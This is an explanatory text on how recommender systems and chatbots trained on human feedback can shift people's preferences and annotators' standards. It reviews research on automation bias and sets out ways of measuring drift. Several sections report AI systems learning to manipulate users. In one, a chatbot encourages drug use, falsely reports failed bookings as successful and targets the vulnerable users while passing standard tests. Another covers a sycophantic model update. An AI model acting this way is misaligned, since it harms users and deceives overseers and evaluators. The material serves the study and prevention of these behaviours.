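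Strong preferences can also produce more engagement than mild ones, according to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). A system can learn to change people's tastes without being programmed to, because training favours whatever raises the reward. The usual measures of engagement don't show whether a person's preferences have changed.

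### A decision process in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function that never changes. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too, and called the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

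- S, the possible situations
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person
- A, the actions the system can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a turns situation s and cognitive state θ into s′ and θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step

A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluation, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. The model therefore doesn't distinguish a revised concept from a changed preference.

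A recommender that collects clicks as they happen gets each reward from the person as they are at that moment. Over a horizon of H steps, it maximises

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. With his original views, Bob rates a step with the videos at −100 and a step without them at 10. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates a step with them at 100 and a step without them at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original views.

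| Horizon | Total if the system always does nothing | Total if it always shows the videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Showing the videos loses 110 on the first step compared with doing nothing and gains 90 on every later step, so it gives a higher total once the horizon is longer than two steps. Two tables in the paper's appendix give an earlier threshold, but these payoffs don't support it.

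The total of 100 for three steps combines Bob's judgements from before and after he became a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob would give the same three steps −300, and the conspiracy theorist would give them 300. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but is glad of the nudges once she has started. Many people would accept the influence on Diana and object to the influence on Bob, so we can't decide from the payoffs alone which version of a person the system should serve. The researchers compared eight possible objectives and found problems with all of them.

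They also proved a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, no chance events and no way back from the second state to the first. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after changing the person than it ever could otherwise, every optimal strategy changes the person when the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss happens only once and the gain keeps accumulating.

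A teacher who labels comments is in a similar position if the developer rewards the learner for approval over several months. The learner might get some early rejections by arguing for its threshold of 70, but if it persuaded the teacher, every later batch would be easier to get approved.

### Why a short horizon helps only partly

With a horizon of one or two steps, the system does not try to influence the original Bob. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and removes the incentive for influence that is rewarded only later. But it can also make the system overlook the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They warn that a longer horizon could let a system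 discover how to make people addicted.

A one-step system can also preserve a change that something else caused. If Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist because of a friend, he then gives 100 to each step with the videos, so the system will keep showing them.

The result also depends on when Bob gives his rating. In the table, he judges each step with the views he had when it began. If he rates it after watching, he is already a conspiracy theorist, and the first step scores 100 instead of −100. Influencing him then increases the reward even with a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF for chatbots resembles this arrangement, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. A persuasive answer can change the standard they judge it by. Asking teachers for their criteria before they see any answers, as Szymanski and colleagues did, would reduce this risk.

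Lengthening the horizon can first create an incentive to influence the person and then remove it. In one of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9 on the third and one point less on each step after that. Influencing the person is the better strategy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tried horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence anyone and might wrongly conclude that 10 was also safe.

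Developers can also lengthen the horizon unintentionally, for example by keeping whichever version of a chatbot earned the most approval over a month. As with the labelling interfaces, this selection steers teachers by favouring a version whose early answers make them easier to please later, although no single training step optimises for later approval.

### Predicting a shift before releasing the system

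Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that developers estimate how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. The researchers first train a neural network to estimate each person's current preferences from their history, using records of what an existing system showed people and what they chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the network learns by predicting the next choice. This requires an assumption about how preferences produce choices, similar to the one in RLHF's preference model.

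The trained network then stands in for the person. The new recommender offers it a list of items, the network simulates a choice, and the researchers add that choice to the person's history. Repeating this many times gives a range of paths that the person's preferences might take under the new system.

The researchers need a baseline, since people's tastes also change for other reasons. The ideal comparison would be a person who could consider all the available content without a recommender narrowing it down. No such person exists, so the researchers simulate a recommender that picks items at random and treat the resulting changes as natural shifts.

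To compare the two paths, they describe each item and each person's preferences as a list of numbers. If xₜ is the item chosen at step t and uₜ is the person's preferences, the item's value to the person is xₜ · uₜ, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The distance between the paths is

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ(new) − xₜ · uₜ(natural)],

where E is the average over simulated paths. Both terms use the items chosen under the new recommender. Suppose the two numbers stand for politics and cooking, and the person watches a purely political video, (1, 0). If their preferences under the new recommender are (0.9, 0.1), the video is worth 0.9 to them. If their preferences would naturally have been (0.3, 0.7), it would have been worth 0.3, so this step adds 0.6 to the distance.

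Finally, the researchers train a recommender with a penalty for such differences. For each item, the recommender's reward is the sum of the item's value to the person as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would naturally have become. The researchers weighted all three equally in their experiments.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
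|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty made choices that were worth about nothing when judged by the users' initial preferences, although it scores best on the usual measure (the first column of numbers). Nearly all of its apparent success came from users' preferences moving towards what it offered. The one-step recommender moved preferences in the same direction, though less far.

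The penalty reversed this pattern. It also reduced the long-horizon system's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe this loss of about 30% as slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement might not.

These results used the users' true preferences, which a real developer wouldn't have. When the researchers relied on the trained network instead, it still ranked the recommender with the penalty above the one without. But it overestimated the one without, putting the sum of that system's three values at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. So the method may be more useful for choosing between two systems than for measuring how much either one would change people's preferences.

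All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences made more predictable choices. This gave the recommender an incentive to push users towards those preferences. The results show that the method can detect and reduce manipulation where it exists, but they don't show how common manipulation is on real platforms.

The random baseline can itself change what people like. On the site with 20,000 football clips and 20 jazz videos, a random recommender would show almost nothing but football, and could turn people into football fans. A developer who wants a natural baseline for a teacher has a similar problem. Comments drawn at random from the website would show how ordinary labelling changes the teacher's standards, but only if the website's mix of comments is a sensible starting point.

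### Evidence from real people

A recommender can change what people see, what they choose from it, or what they would want if they could choose freely. Experiments provide good evidence for the first two effects but limited evidence for the third.

The study closest to a teacher's task is *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang, 2013). It examines anchoring, in which a displayed recommendation pulls people's own ratings towards it. Carroll and colleagues cite it as evidence that recommenders can affect preferences. But the displayed number may change how someone uses the rating scale without changing how much they enjoy the item, as the social security digits did with prices. Either way, if a labelling tool displays the learner's predicted score and teachers' ratings drift towards it, the learner is trained partly on its own predictions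 as if they were independent judgements.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) measured how far recommendations change what people watch on Netflix. They fitted a statistical model to two million US users' choices among about 7,000 titles. According to the model, replacing Netflix's recommender with random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%.

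They also asked why someone who gets a recommendation for a title is more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. About 51% of the difference arose because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them, and another 42% because recommendations have a larger effect on the people Netflix targets than on others. Only 7% came from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone.

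A developer would want this kind of breakdown for agreement between a teacher and a learner, but this one concerns choices, not tastes. It also relies on the assumption that the remaining variation in recommendations is as good as random once the model accounts for what Netflix knows about a user. In a separate randomised experiment, the researchers changed how often Netflix recommended different categories. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch between correlated at 0.86 with the results, which makes the assumption more credible.

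*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed a large field experiment that followed people for longer. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform carried a campaign of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

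The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% in the week it ran. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of the users' recommendations that were for videos about games was also 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share for books was 2.4% lower.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating some people's interest in celebrities. When the campaign showed these people celebrity videos, which they had rarely been shown before, they responded, and the system raised its estimate of their interest. On this account, the campaign changed the system's estimates but not the people's tastes. In support, the researchers found that recommendations increased most for categories whose audiences overlapped with those for celebrity videos.

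Because the platform assigned users at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign changed both exposure and choices. The explanation is less certain. If the system was correcting its mistakes about people, the effect should have been largest for users whose interest in celebrities it had only partly detected. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between groups of users weren't statistically significant. People also became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better matching, but it could also have happened because people's tastes moved towards their new feeds. Showing the treatment and control groups the same random selection of videos afterwards would help separate these explanations, since a difference in their choices would then reflect a change in the people rather than in their feeds.

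The result is also a warning for developers who use reminders and reference examples to keep teachers' standards steady. These methods change what teachers do, and a learner trained on their responses will change too.

Few experiments measure people's attitudes separately from their behaviour on the platform. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, review the live experiments and find that the results often conflict. Some experiments found that recommenders broaden what individuals consume, and others found that recommenders narrow it. The review cites a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes. That finding weighs against the simulations of 2022, though political attitudes are probably harder to change than a new labeller's idea of what counts as rude.

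Barlacchi and colleagues also ran their own simulation, based on Amazon purchase records, repeatedly retraining recommenders on the purchases that followed. Individuals bought a wider range of products, but overall purchases became concentrated on fewer items, and with some recommenders people's purchases grew more alike. Something similar could happen to teachers who share a learner.

### Chat models that learn from users' approval

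Companies increasingly want to train chatbots on feedback from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because it is free and reflects what users like. Such training gives a chatbot much the same incentives as a recommender system. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when some users approve of answers that are bad for them. The researchers used language models to simulate the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on those users' ratings. The next round used the newly trained version.

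Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement, and to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In the setting most like Bob's, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

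They trained the chatbot over horizons of only one or two steps. They also tried horizons of up to ten, but the training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase much. So the experiment confirms that a short horizon doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't test whether a long one is worse.

When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful answers, the chatbot learned to give harmful answers to those users and behave well with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. A held-out panel could miss the problem too, if none of its members resembled the vulnerable 2%. A developer would have to read conversations with different kinds of users separately, because an average over all users would look fine.

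The researchers' remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, but it improved scores on standard tests. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it started talking users out of booking instead.

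Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are usually harder to target, because the model has no information about the person who will rate its answer. The exception is when annotators hold conversations with the model, as they often do in interactive alignment. A learner could then treat teachers who are easy to persuade differently from those who aren't, as the robot arm did with adaptable and stubborn users.

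None of this shows that a chatbot changed anyone's preferences. The researchers decided in advance which simulated users would reward bad answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. Wen and colleagues' study with human evaluators makes the general problem more credible, but it concerned mistakes people failed to notice.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings recorded whether people liked the answers when they read them, so OpenAI could not tell from them whether the answers had changed what people wanted.

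## Deciding when people see the machine's answer: automation bias

A labelling tool can show the learner's answer before the teacher judges, afterwards, or not at all. Developers often show it first because checking an answer seems quicker than working one out, but this order increases the risk of automation bias.

Suppose the learner suggests that a comment with a hostility score of 50 is acceptable. The teacher's boundary is 40, so they would call it toxic if they were working alone. They might accept the suggestion just because it is on the screen. They might also keep marking such comments as acceptable after the developer has switched the suggestions off. Or they might work less carefully once the suggestions are gone and make mistakes of every kind.

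Of these, only continuing to accept comments between 40 and 70 suggests that the teacher has adopted the learner's standard. A teacher who follows a suggestion on the screen may still have their old standard, and scattered mistakes suggest that the teacher has lost skill or is making less effort.

### Suggested labels that become the test answers

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how suggestions change labels by hiring 410 crowdworkers to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines, using 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some worked without suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels, either in a line of text under the excerpt, with or without a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted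 in the form.

When people worked alone, a majority of the five people chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When they saw the proposals, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the display. With highlighted labels, all five chose 38% of GPT-4's labels, up from 8%.

The researchers then tested GPT-4 using the majority labels as the correct answers. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both tests, so the increase came entirely from the difference in people's labels.

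Having five reviewers didn't prevent this, because all five had seen the same suggestions. Their agreement also made the labels look more reliable, since developers usually treat agreement among annotators as a sign of quality. The effect could change a study's conclusions. The majority identified "basing decisions on data" as a motive in four excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them.

These themes have no objectively correct answers, so the suggestions may have been better than the unaided labels. But GPT-4 and another model, Llama, agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unaided people. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the models may understand some labels differently from people. If so, annotators who accept the suggestions help measure the model's concept.

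The suggestions didn't save time. People working alone took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, compared with 66 for those who saw highlighted labels and about 78 for those who saw suggestions as text. Some of the difference is because the groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. These groups felt more confident than the people working alone and failed simple comprehension checks no more often, so inattention is unlikely to explain the results. But the annotators never went back to working alone, so the experiment can't show whether their own standards had changed.

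A simplified version of a model in Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, shows how someone can follow a wrong suggestion without any change of standard. For a person with no initial leaning,

odds that the comment is toxic = E × A^β,

where E is the strength of the evidence in the comment and A is the strength of the evidence in the machine's answer. Suppose the wording makes "toxic" three times as likely as "acceptable", so E is 3, and the learner's answer of "acceptable" should halve those odds, so A is ½. A person who weighs the answer correctly has a β of 1, gets odds of 1.5 and calls the comment toxic. A person who gives it too much weight might have a β of 2. Their odds are 0.75, so they call it acceptable. If the developer hides the suggestion, the odds for both people return to 3.

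### Errors that continue after the advice stops

In some experiments, people's judgements didn't fully return to what they would have been without the AI. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark. For the other half, the rule was reversed. An invented AI labelled most samples correctly but always got one type wrong. Under the first rule, it called samples with 40% dark cells positive and samples with 30% negative, as if the boundary lay between 30% and 40% instead of at 50%.

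In the first experiment, 169 students either had the AI's advice or worked alone. Those with the advice misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten samples the AI got wrong, compared with 0.69 for those without it. This shows only that people followed bad advice while they could see it.

The second experiment, with 199 people, added a phase in which everyone worked alone. In the third, 197 people did one phase with the AI and one without, in either order. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three later experiments by the same researchers. The last had 243 participants and included a group who worked alone throughout. The table gives the share of errors on the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

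| Experiment | Group | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, third | With AI, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| | With AI and a warning, then alone | 32% | 15% |
| | Alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

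In the two experiments that included a group who worked without the AI throughout, unwarned participants still made roughly half of the extra errors after they lost the AI's help. In the 2023 experiments, people made almost no errors on other types of sample, so they hadn't simply become careless.

Participants also saw samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled and the rule didn't cover. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.91 of these five samples in the direction of its error, compared with 2.15 for those who hadn't. We would expect this if their boundary had moved, because a sample with 50% dark cells is clearly positive to someone whose boundary is 35%.

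Vicente and Matute also consider whether people needed time to start looking carefully again after relying on the labels. The results for the equal samples make it less likely that this explains the whole effect. But participants had learned an explicit rule and probably still knew that the majority colour decided the diagnosis, so their concept of the disease may have stayed the same even though the boundary they applied had moved. The unaided phase also came straight after the aided one, so the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts.

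Noticing the AI's mistakes didn't reliably protect people. In the third experiment of 2023, 81% of participants said they had noticed some mistakes. The evidence on warnings is mixed. In the first experiment of 2026, students told that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong made fewer errors while they had the advice than students told nothing about its accuracy, but the groups didn't differ significantly afterwards. A general warning reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, the warned group's error rate (15%) didn't differ significantly from that of the unwarned group (24%) or of people who had always worked alone (6%). Warnings also made no significant difference for the equal samples in the first two experiments.

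None of these participants was a trained diagnostician. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, says that the 2023 experiments therefore have very limited implications for physicians. However, Vicente and Matute cite a study by Adam and colleagues in which biased advice strongly influenced both experts and non-experts deciding how to respond to mental health emergencies, though participants could see that advice. In 2026 they also cited a case study by Kwong and colleagues, who believe that a group of clinicians intuitively picked up a model's criteria after repeatedly seeing its predictions. One case study can't show how often this happens. Annotators probably fall between students in a laboratory and clinicians, since they have more practice than the students but often less training than the clinicians.

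### A bias that passes from people to a model and back

The researchers in the tissue experiments invented the AI's error, but in interactive alignment the learner's errors can come from its teachers. Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias from people to an AI and back to people, in experiments with 1,401 participants in total. They reported the results in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

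In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. A new group of 50 people first did the task alone, then did 300 more trials with the network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs.

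For comparison, the researchers built the same chain with people in place of the network. Fifty people saw the first group's answers and then judged new faces, and another 50 worked with those people's answers.

| Share of sets called "more sad" | Chain with a network | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53% | 53% |
| Network or people who learned from the first group | 65% | 55% |
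| New group, working alone | 50% | 51% |
| New group's own first answers, average while working with a partner | 56% | 51% |

With the network, the share of the new group's first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. With human partners, that share did not change significantly.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. A model that can't predict an answer from the picture will be right most often if it always gives the more common answer. When the researchers trained the network on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias, it called every set "more sad". Besides adding noise, inconsistent labels from teachers can therefore lead a model to turn a slight bias into a strong one, which the teachers may then see in its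 answers.

The researchers also separated the effect of the network's answers from the effect of knowing they came from an AI. They told some people that the network was a person and others that a human partner was an AI.

| Partner | What people believed it was | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed | First answers of "more sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 61% |
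| Network | Person | 17% | 55% |
| Person | AI | 32% | 55% |
| Person | Person | 11% | No significant change from baseline |

The label affected whether people changed an answer on the spot far more than the content of the partner's answers did. The content mattered at least as much as the label for the drift in people's first answers. So teachers may be less likely to accept a suggestion if the developer stops telling them it comes from AI, but they could still learn the AI's bias.

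People gave their first answers before they saw the network's answer to the same faces, so they can't have been copying it. But they were still working with the network at the time, and Glickman and Sharot didn't test whether the bias lasted. The tissue experiments provide better evidence on whether bias lasts because they tested people who were no longer using the AI. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports other experiments in which biased AI amplified people's bias, this time about images of White men and women, in several samples of adults.

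People can learn from an accurate machine in the same way. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's estimates by about 2 points over their baseline. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Relative to baseline, the two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. A developer therefore can't rely on teachers to report how much a biased learner has influenced them.

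### Doing worse alone after getting help

People can also perform worse after losing an AI's help even if they haven't adopted its standard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Two used fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and the third used reading comprehension. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, and the other worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

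People could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
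| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except for skipping in the second experiment. The gap in the first experiment is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants who had got their answers from the AI. When the researchers instead excluded people based on a test taken before the experiment, the gap in solved problems fell from 16 points to 6.

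In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that asking for hints prevents the loss. The group without AI had also spent the session practising, so some of the gap may come from practice the AI users missed rather than skill they lost.

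If teachers who have relied on an AI's suggestions start skipping difficult comments once the suggestions are removed, the problem is skill or effort. It doesn't mean their standard has changed, any more than skipping a fraction problem means someone has changed their view of arithmetic. If they still label those comments but consistently put the boundary where the AI did, their standard has probably moved.

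### Judging before seeing the suggestion

As a precaution, developers can have teachers label each item before they see the learner's answer and again afterwards. The difference between the two labels shows how much agreement the learner's answer produced.

Showing teachers the learner's answers can raise measured agreement a lot. Suppose a teacher and a learner initially agree on 70% of comments, and the teacher switches to the learner's answer on a third of the rest after seeing it, as people did in the faces experiment. Agreement rises to 80% although the learner hasn't changed. A developer who saves only the final answers will credit the learner with those ten points.

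Saving the first answers avoids this problem but doesn't make them fully independent of the machine's suggestions. In the faces experiment, everyone judged first on every trial, and their first answers still drifted by about ten points over 300 trials. Judging first keeps the suggestion for an item from influencing that item's label, but what the teacher learned from earlier suggestions can still influence it.

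A longer period of working alone doesn't seem to help much either. Vicente and Matute expected that people who began without the AI would later resist its errors. In their third experiment, one group first classified 40 samples alone and got only 7% of the critical type wrong. Once they had the AI, they got 37% wrong, the same share as people who had started with it.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see a suggestion before or after judging the same items, so they don't directly measure how the order affects accuracy, time or agreement. Judging first should take roughly as long as judging alone, which was 54 seconds per excerpt in the experiment with community conversations, plus any time spent reconsidering. Showing the suggestions first saved no measured time in that experiment, so having people judge first may add less time than a developer with a similar task expects.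 It could add much more on easy items, where people can confirm a correct label at a glance.

Rastogi and colleagues kept the usual order but gave people more time. In their first experiment, extra time reduced people's tendency to stay with the AI's answer. In the second, they gave people more time when the AI was less confident, and explained this to them. This helped people reject wrong low-confidence answers, but overall performance was about the same as under the other ways of dividing the time. Allocating time by confidence would do little about a learner's confident mistakes, such as a toxicity boundary that it consistently applies in the wrong place.

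### Exposure without advice

People may pick up a machine's biases even when it isn't advising them on a task. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. Participants chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

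The best-known example outside the laboratory is the spread of words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve". In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for these words in speech, because someone who writes "delve" may have pasted it from a chatbot. In the latest version of the study, they analysed 737,083 hours of mostly unscripted podcasts.

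The use of a word might already have been rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers compared each word's use after the release with a prediction. They based the prediction on a mixture of other words that ChatGPT doesn't particularly favour and whose use had followed the same path before the release. In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared 44% more than predicted, or in 144 episodes for every 100 predicted. When the researchers repeated the analysis using various earlier dates as the release date, they found no such effect for the words ChatGPT favours.

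This is still weaker evidence than an experiment would give. ChatGPT became available to almost everyone at once, so there was no comparable group of unexposed speakers. The recordings don't show who had used it, who had picked up the word from other people, or whether individual speakers had changed, since different people appear in different months. The increase in "delve" also reversed, and its use fell below the predicted level after people began to associate it with AI and OpenAI's newer models used it less. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) found a smaller effect in machine-learning conference talks than in the written abstracts of papers, but cautions that speech and writing are hard to compare directly.

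Yakura and colleagues added an experiment with 496 people to test the effect on individuals. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

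This is good evidence that a short conversation can change what people say soon afterwards. But "mug" and "cup" are both acceptable, and a person who switches between them hasn't necessarily changed their idea of what counts as either. People also adopt each other's words when they talk. The result matters more if teachers are judging style, because they may come to prefer phrasing they have recently read in a chatbot's answers.

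It also makes a held-out panel harder to assemble, because people who have never used the learner may have spent months talking to similar chatbots. If those chatbots have shifted the panel's standards in the same direction as the teachers', comparing the two groups will underestimate how much AI has changed the teachers' standards.

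## Measuring whether the teacher moved and what caused it

Because chatbots may have influenced a held-out panel too, it is safer to compare teachers with their own earlier judgements, and with similar people whom the developer has assigned at random to work under different conditions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the teachers' judgements before their first contact with the learner.
2. Set some of the judged items aside as anchor items, and mix them into later work without announcing them.
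3. Assign people at random to work with the learner, with no machine, with a frozen machine, or with a machine that someone else is training.
4. Test everyone without the machine at the end of training, and again some weeks later.

### Before the first contact

Part of the baseline should come before teachers hear that an AI will learn from them, because that news alone can change their answers. It should include their labels, a short statement of the rule behind them, and a few choices unrelated to training.

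Measuring the baseline too late can make it look as though training changed people when it didn't. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment on ways of preparing people to work with Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. Between two surveys, beliefs changed significantly more in the trained group than in the control group. But the researchers ran the first survey after the first task, when the training had already begun, and the trained group's scores were low by then. Once the researchers adjusted for those low scores, no difference was significant. They concluded that the trained group was probably returning to where it had started.

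Asking teachers afterwards to recall their old standard is no substitute for measuring it beforehand, because they may misremember it. For the same reason, patients' revised ratings in the research on response shift didn't prove that their standards had changed.

### Choosing and reading anchor items

A changed answer to an anchor item may be very weak evidence that the teacher moved, because people often answer the same question differently at different times. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts scored some proposals again after about three months; 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) found that some people's accuracy changed considerably as they each labelled 200 images in a row, with no machine involved.

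The direction of the changes helps separate drift from inconsistency. Suppose a teacher rejudges 100 anchor comments and changes 20 labels. If ten went from toxic to acceptable and ten went the other way, the teacher is inconsistent but hasn't become more lenient. If 18 went from toxic to acceptable and two went the other way, leniency is the likely explanation. By McNemar's test, a split that uneven would occur about once in 2,500 tries if changes were equally likely in both directions.

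*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, used the test on two annotators who each labelled 80 hidden repeats. One gave the same label as before on 61 of them and the other on 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying", so there was no sign of drift. The second annotator's share of "annoying" labels jumped between two batches labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch. A developer who compared only the start with the end could have mistaken this jump for a gradual trend.

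People who remember their old answer may repeat it, which can hide a real change. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) asked people the same question twice in one survey, about 20 minutes apart. Sixty per cent gave the same answer, and an estimated 17% did so from memory. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) found that people remembered far less after four months, though they were more likely to remember extreme answers.

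Using more anchors also helps reduce the effect of memory. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, found that memory was a serious problem when people repeatedly rated a single item, but changed the variance of the ratings by only about 10% when there were nine or more items.

*Test–retest stability of patient experience items* notes that long gaps are also a problem because the thing being measured may have changed, while over short gaps people remember their answers. One way around this is to repeat each anchor only once. A developer could collect labels for 60 comments at the start, divide the comments at random into three sets of 20, and repeat one set halfway through training, one at the end and one some weeks later. Borderline comments are the most useful because a small shift in the boundary will change their labels.

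When teachers compare pairs of answers, the developer can also swap the order within each pair, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did. That study also included pairs of identical answers to check attention, and annotators gave these the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. A teacher who fails such checks has probably stopped concentrating, so changes in their anchor labels are poor evidence of a new standard.

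### What each comparison group rules out

Finding the cause of a shift requires people who did the same work under different conditions.

| Comparison group | What its members judge | What a difference from the main group rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Similar items, with no AI output among them | That practice, tiredness, the news or the passing of time explains the whole shift |
| Frozen machine | Output from the starting version of the learner, which never changes | That an AI that never changed would have had the same effect |
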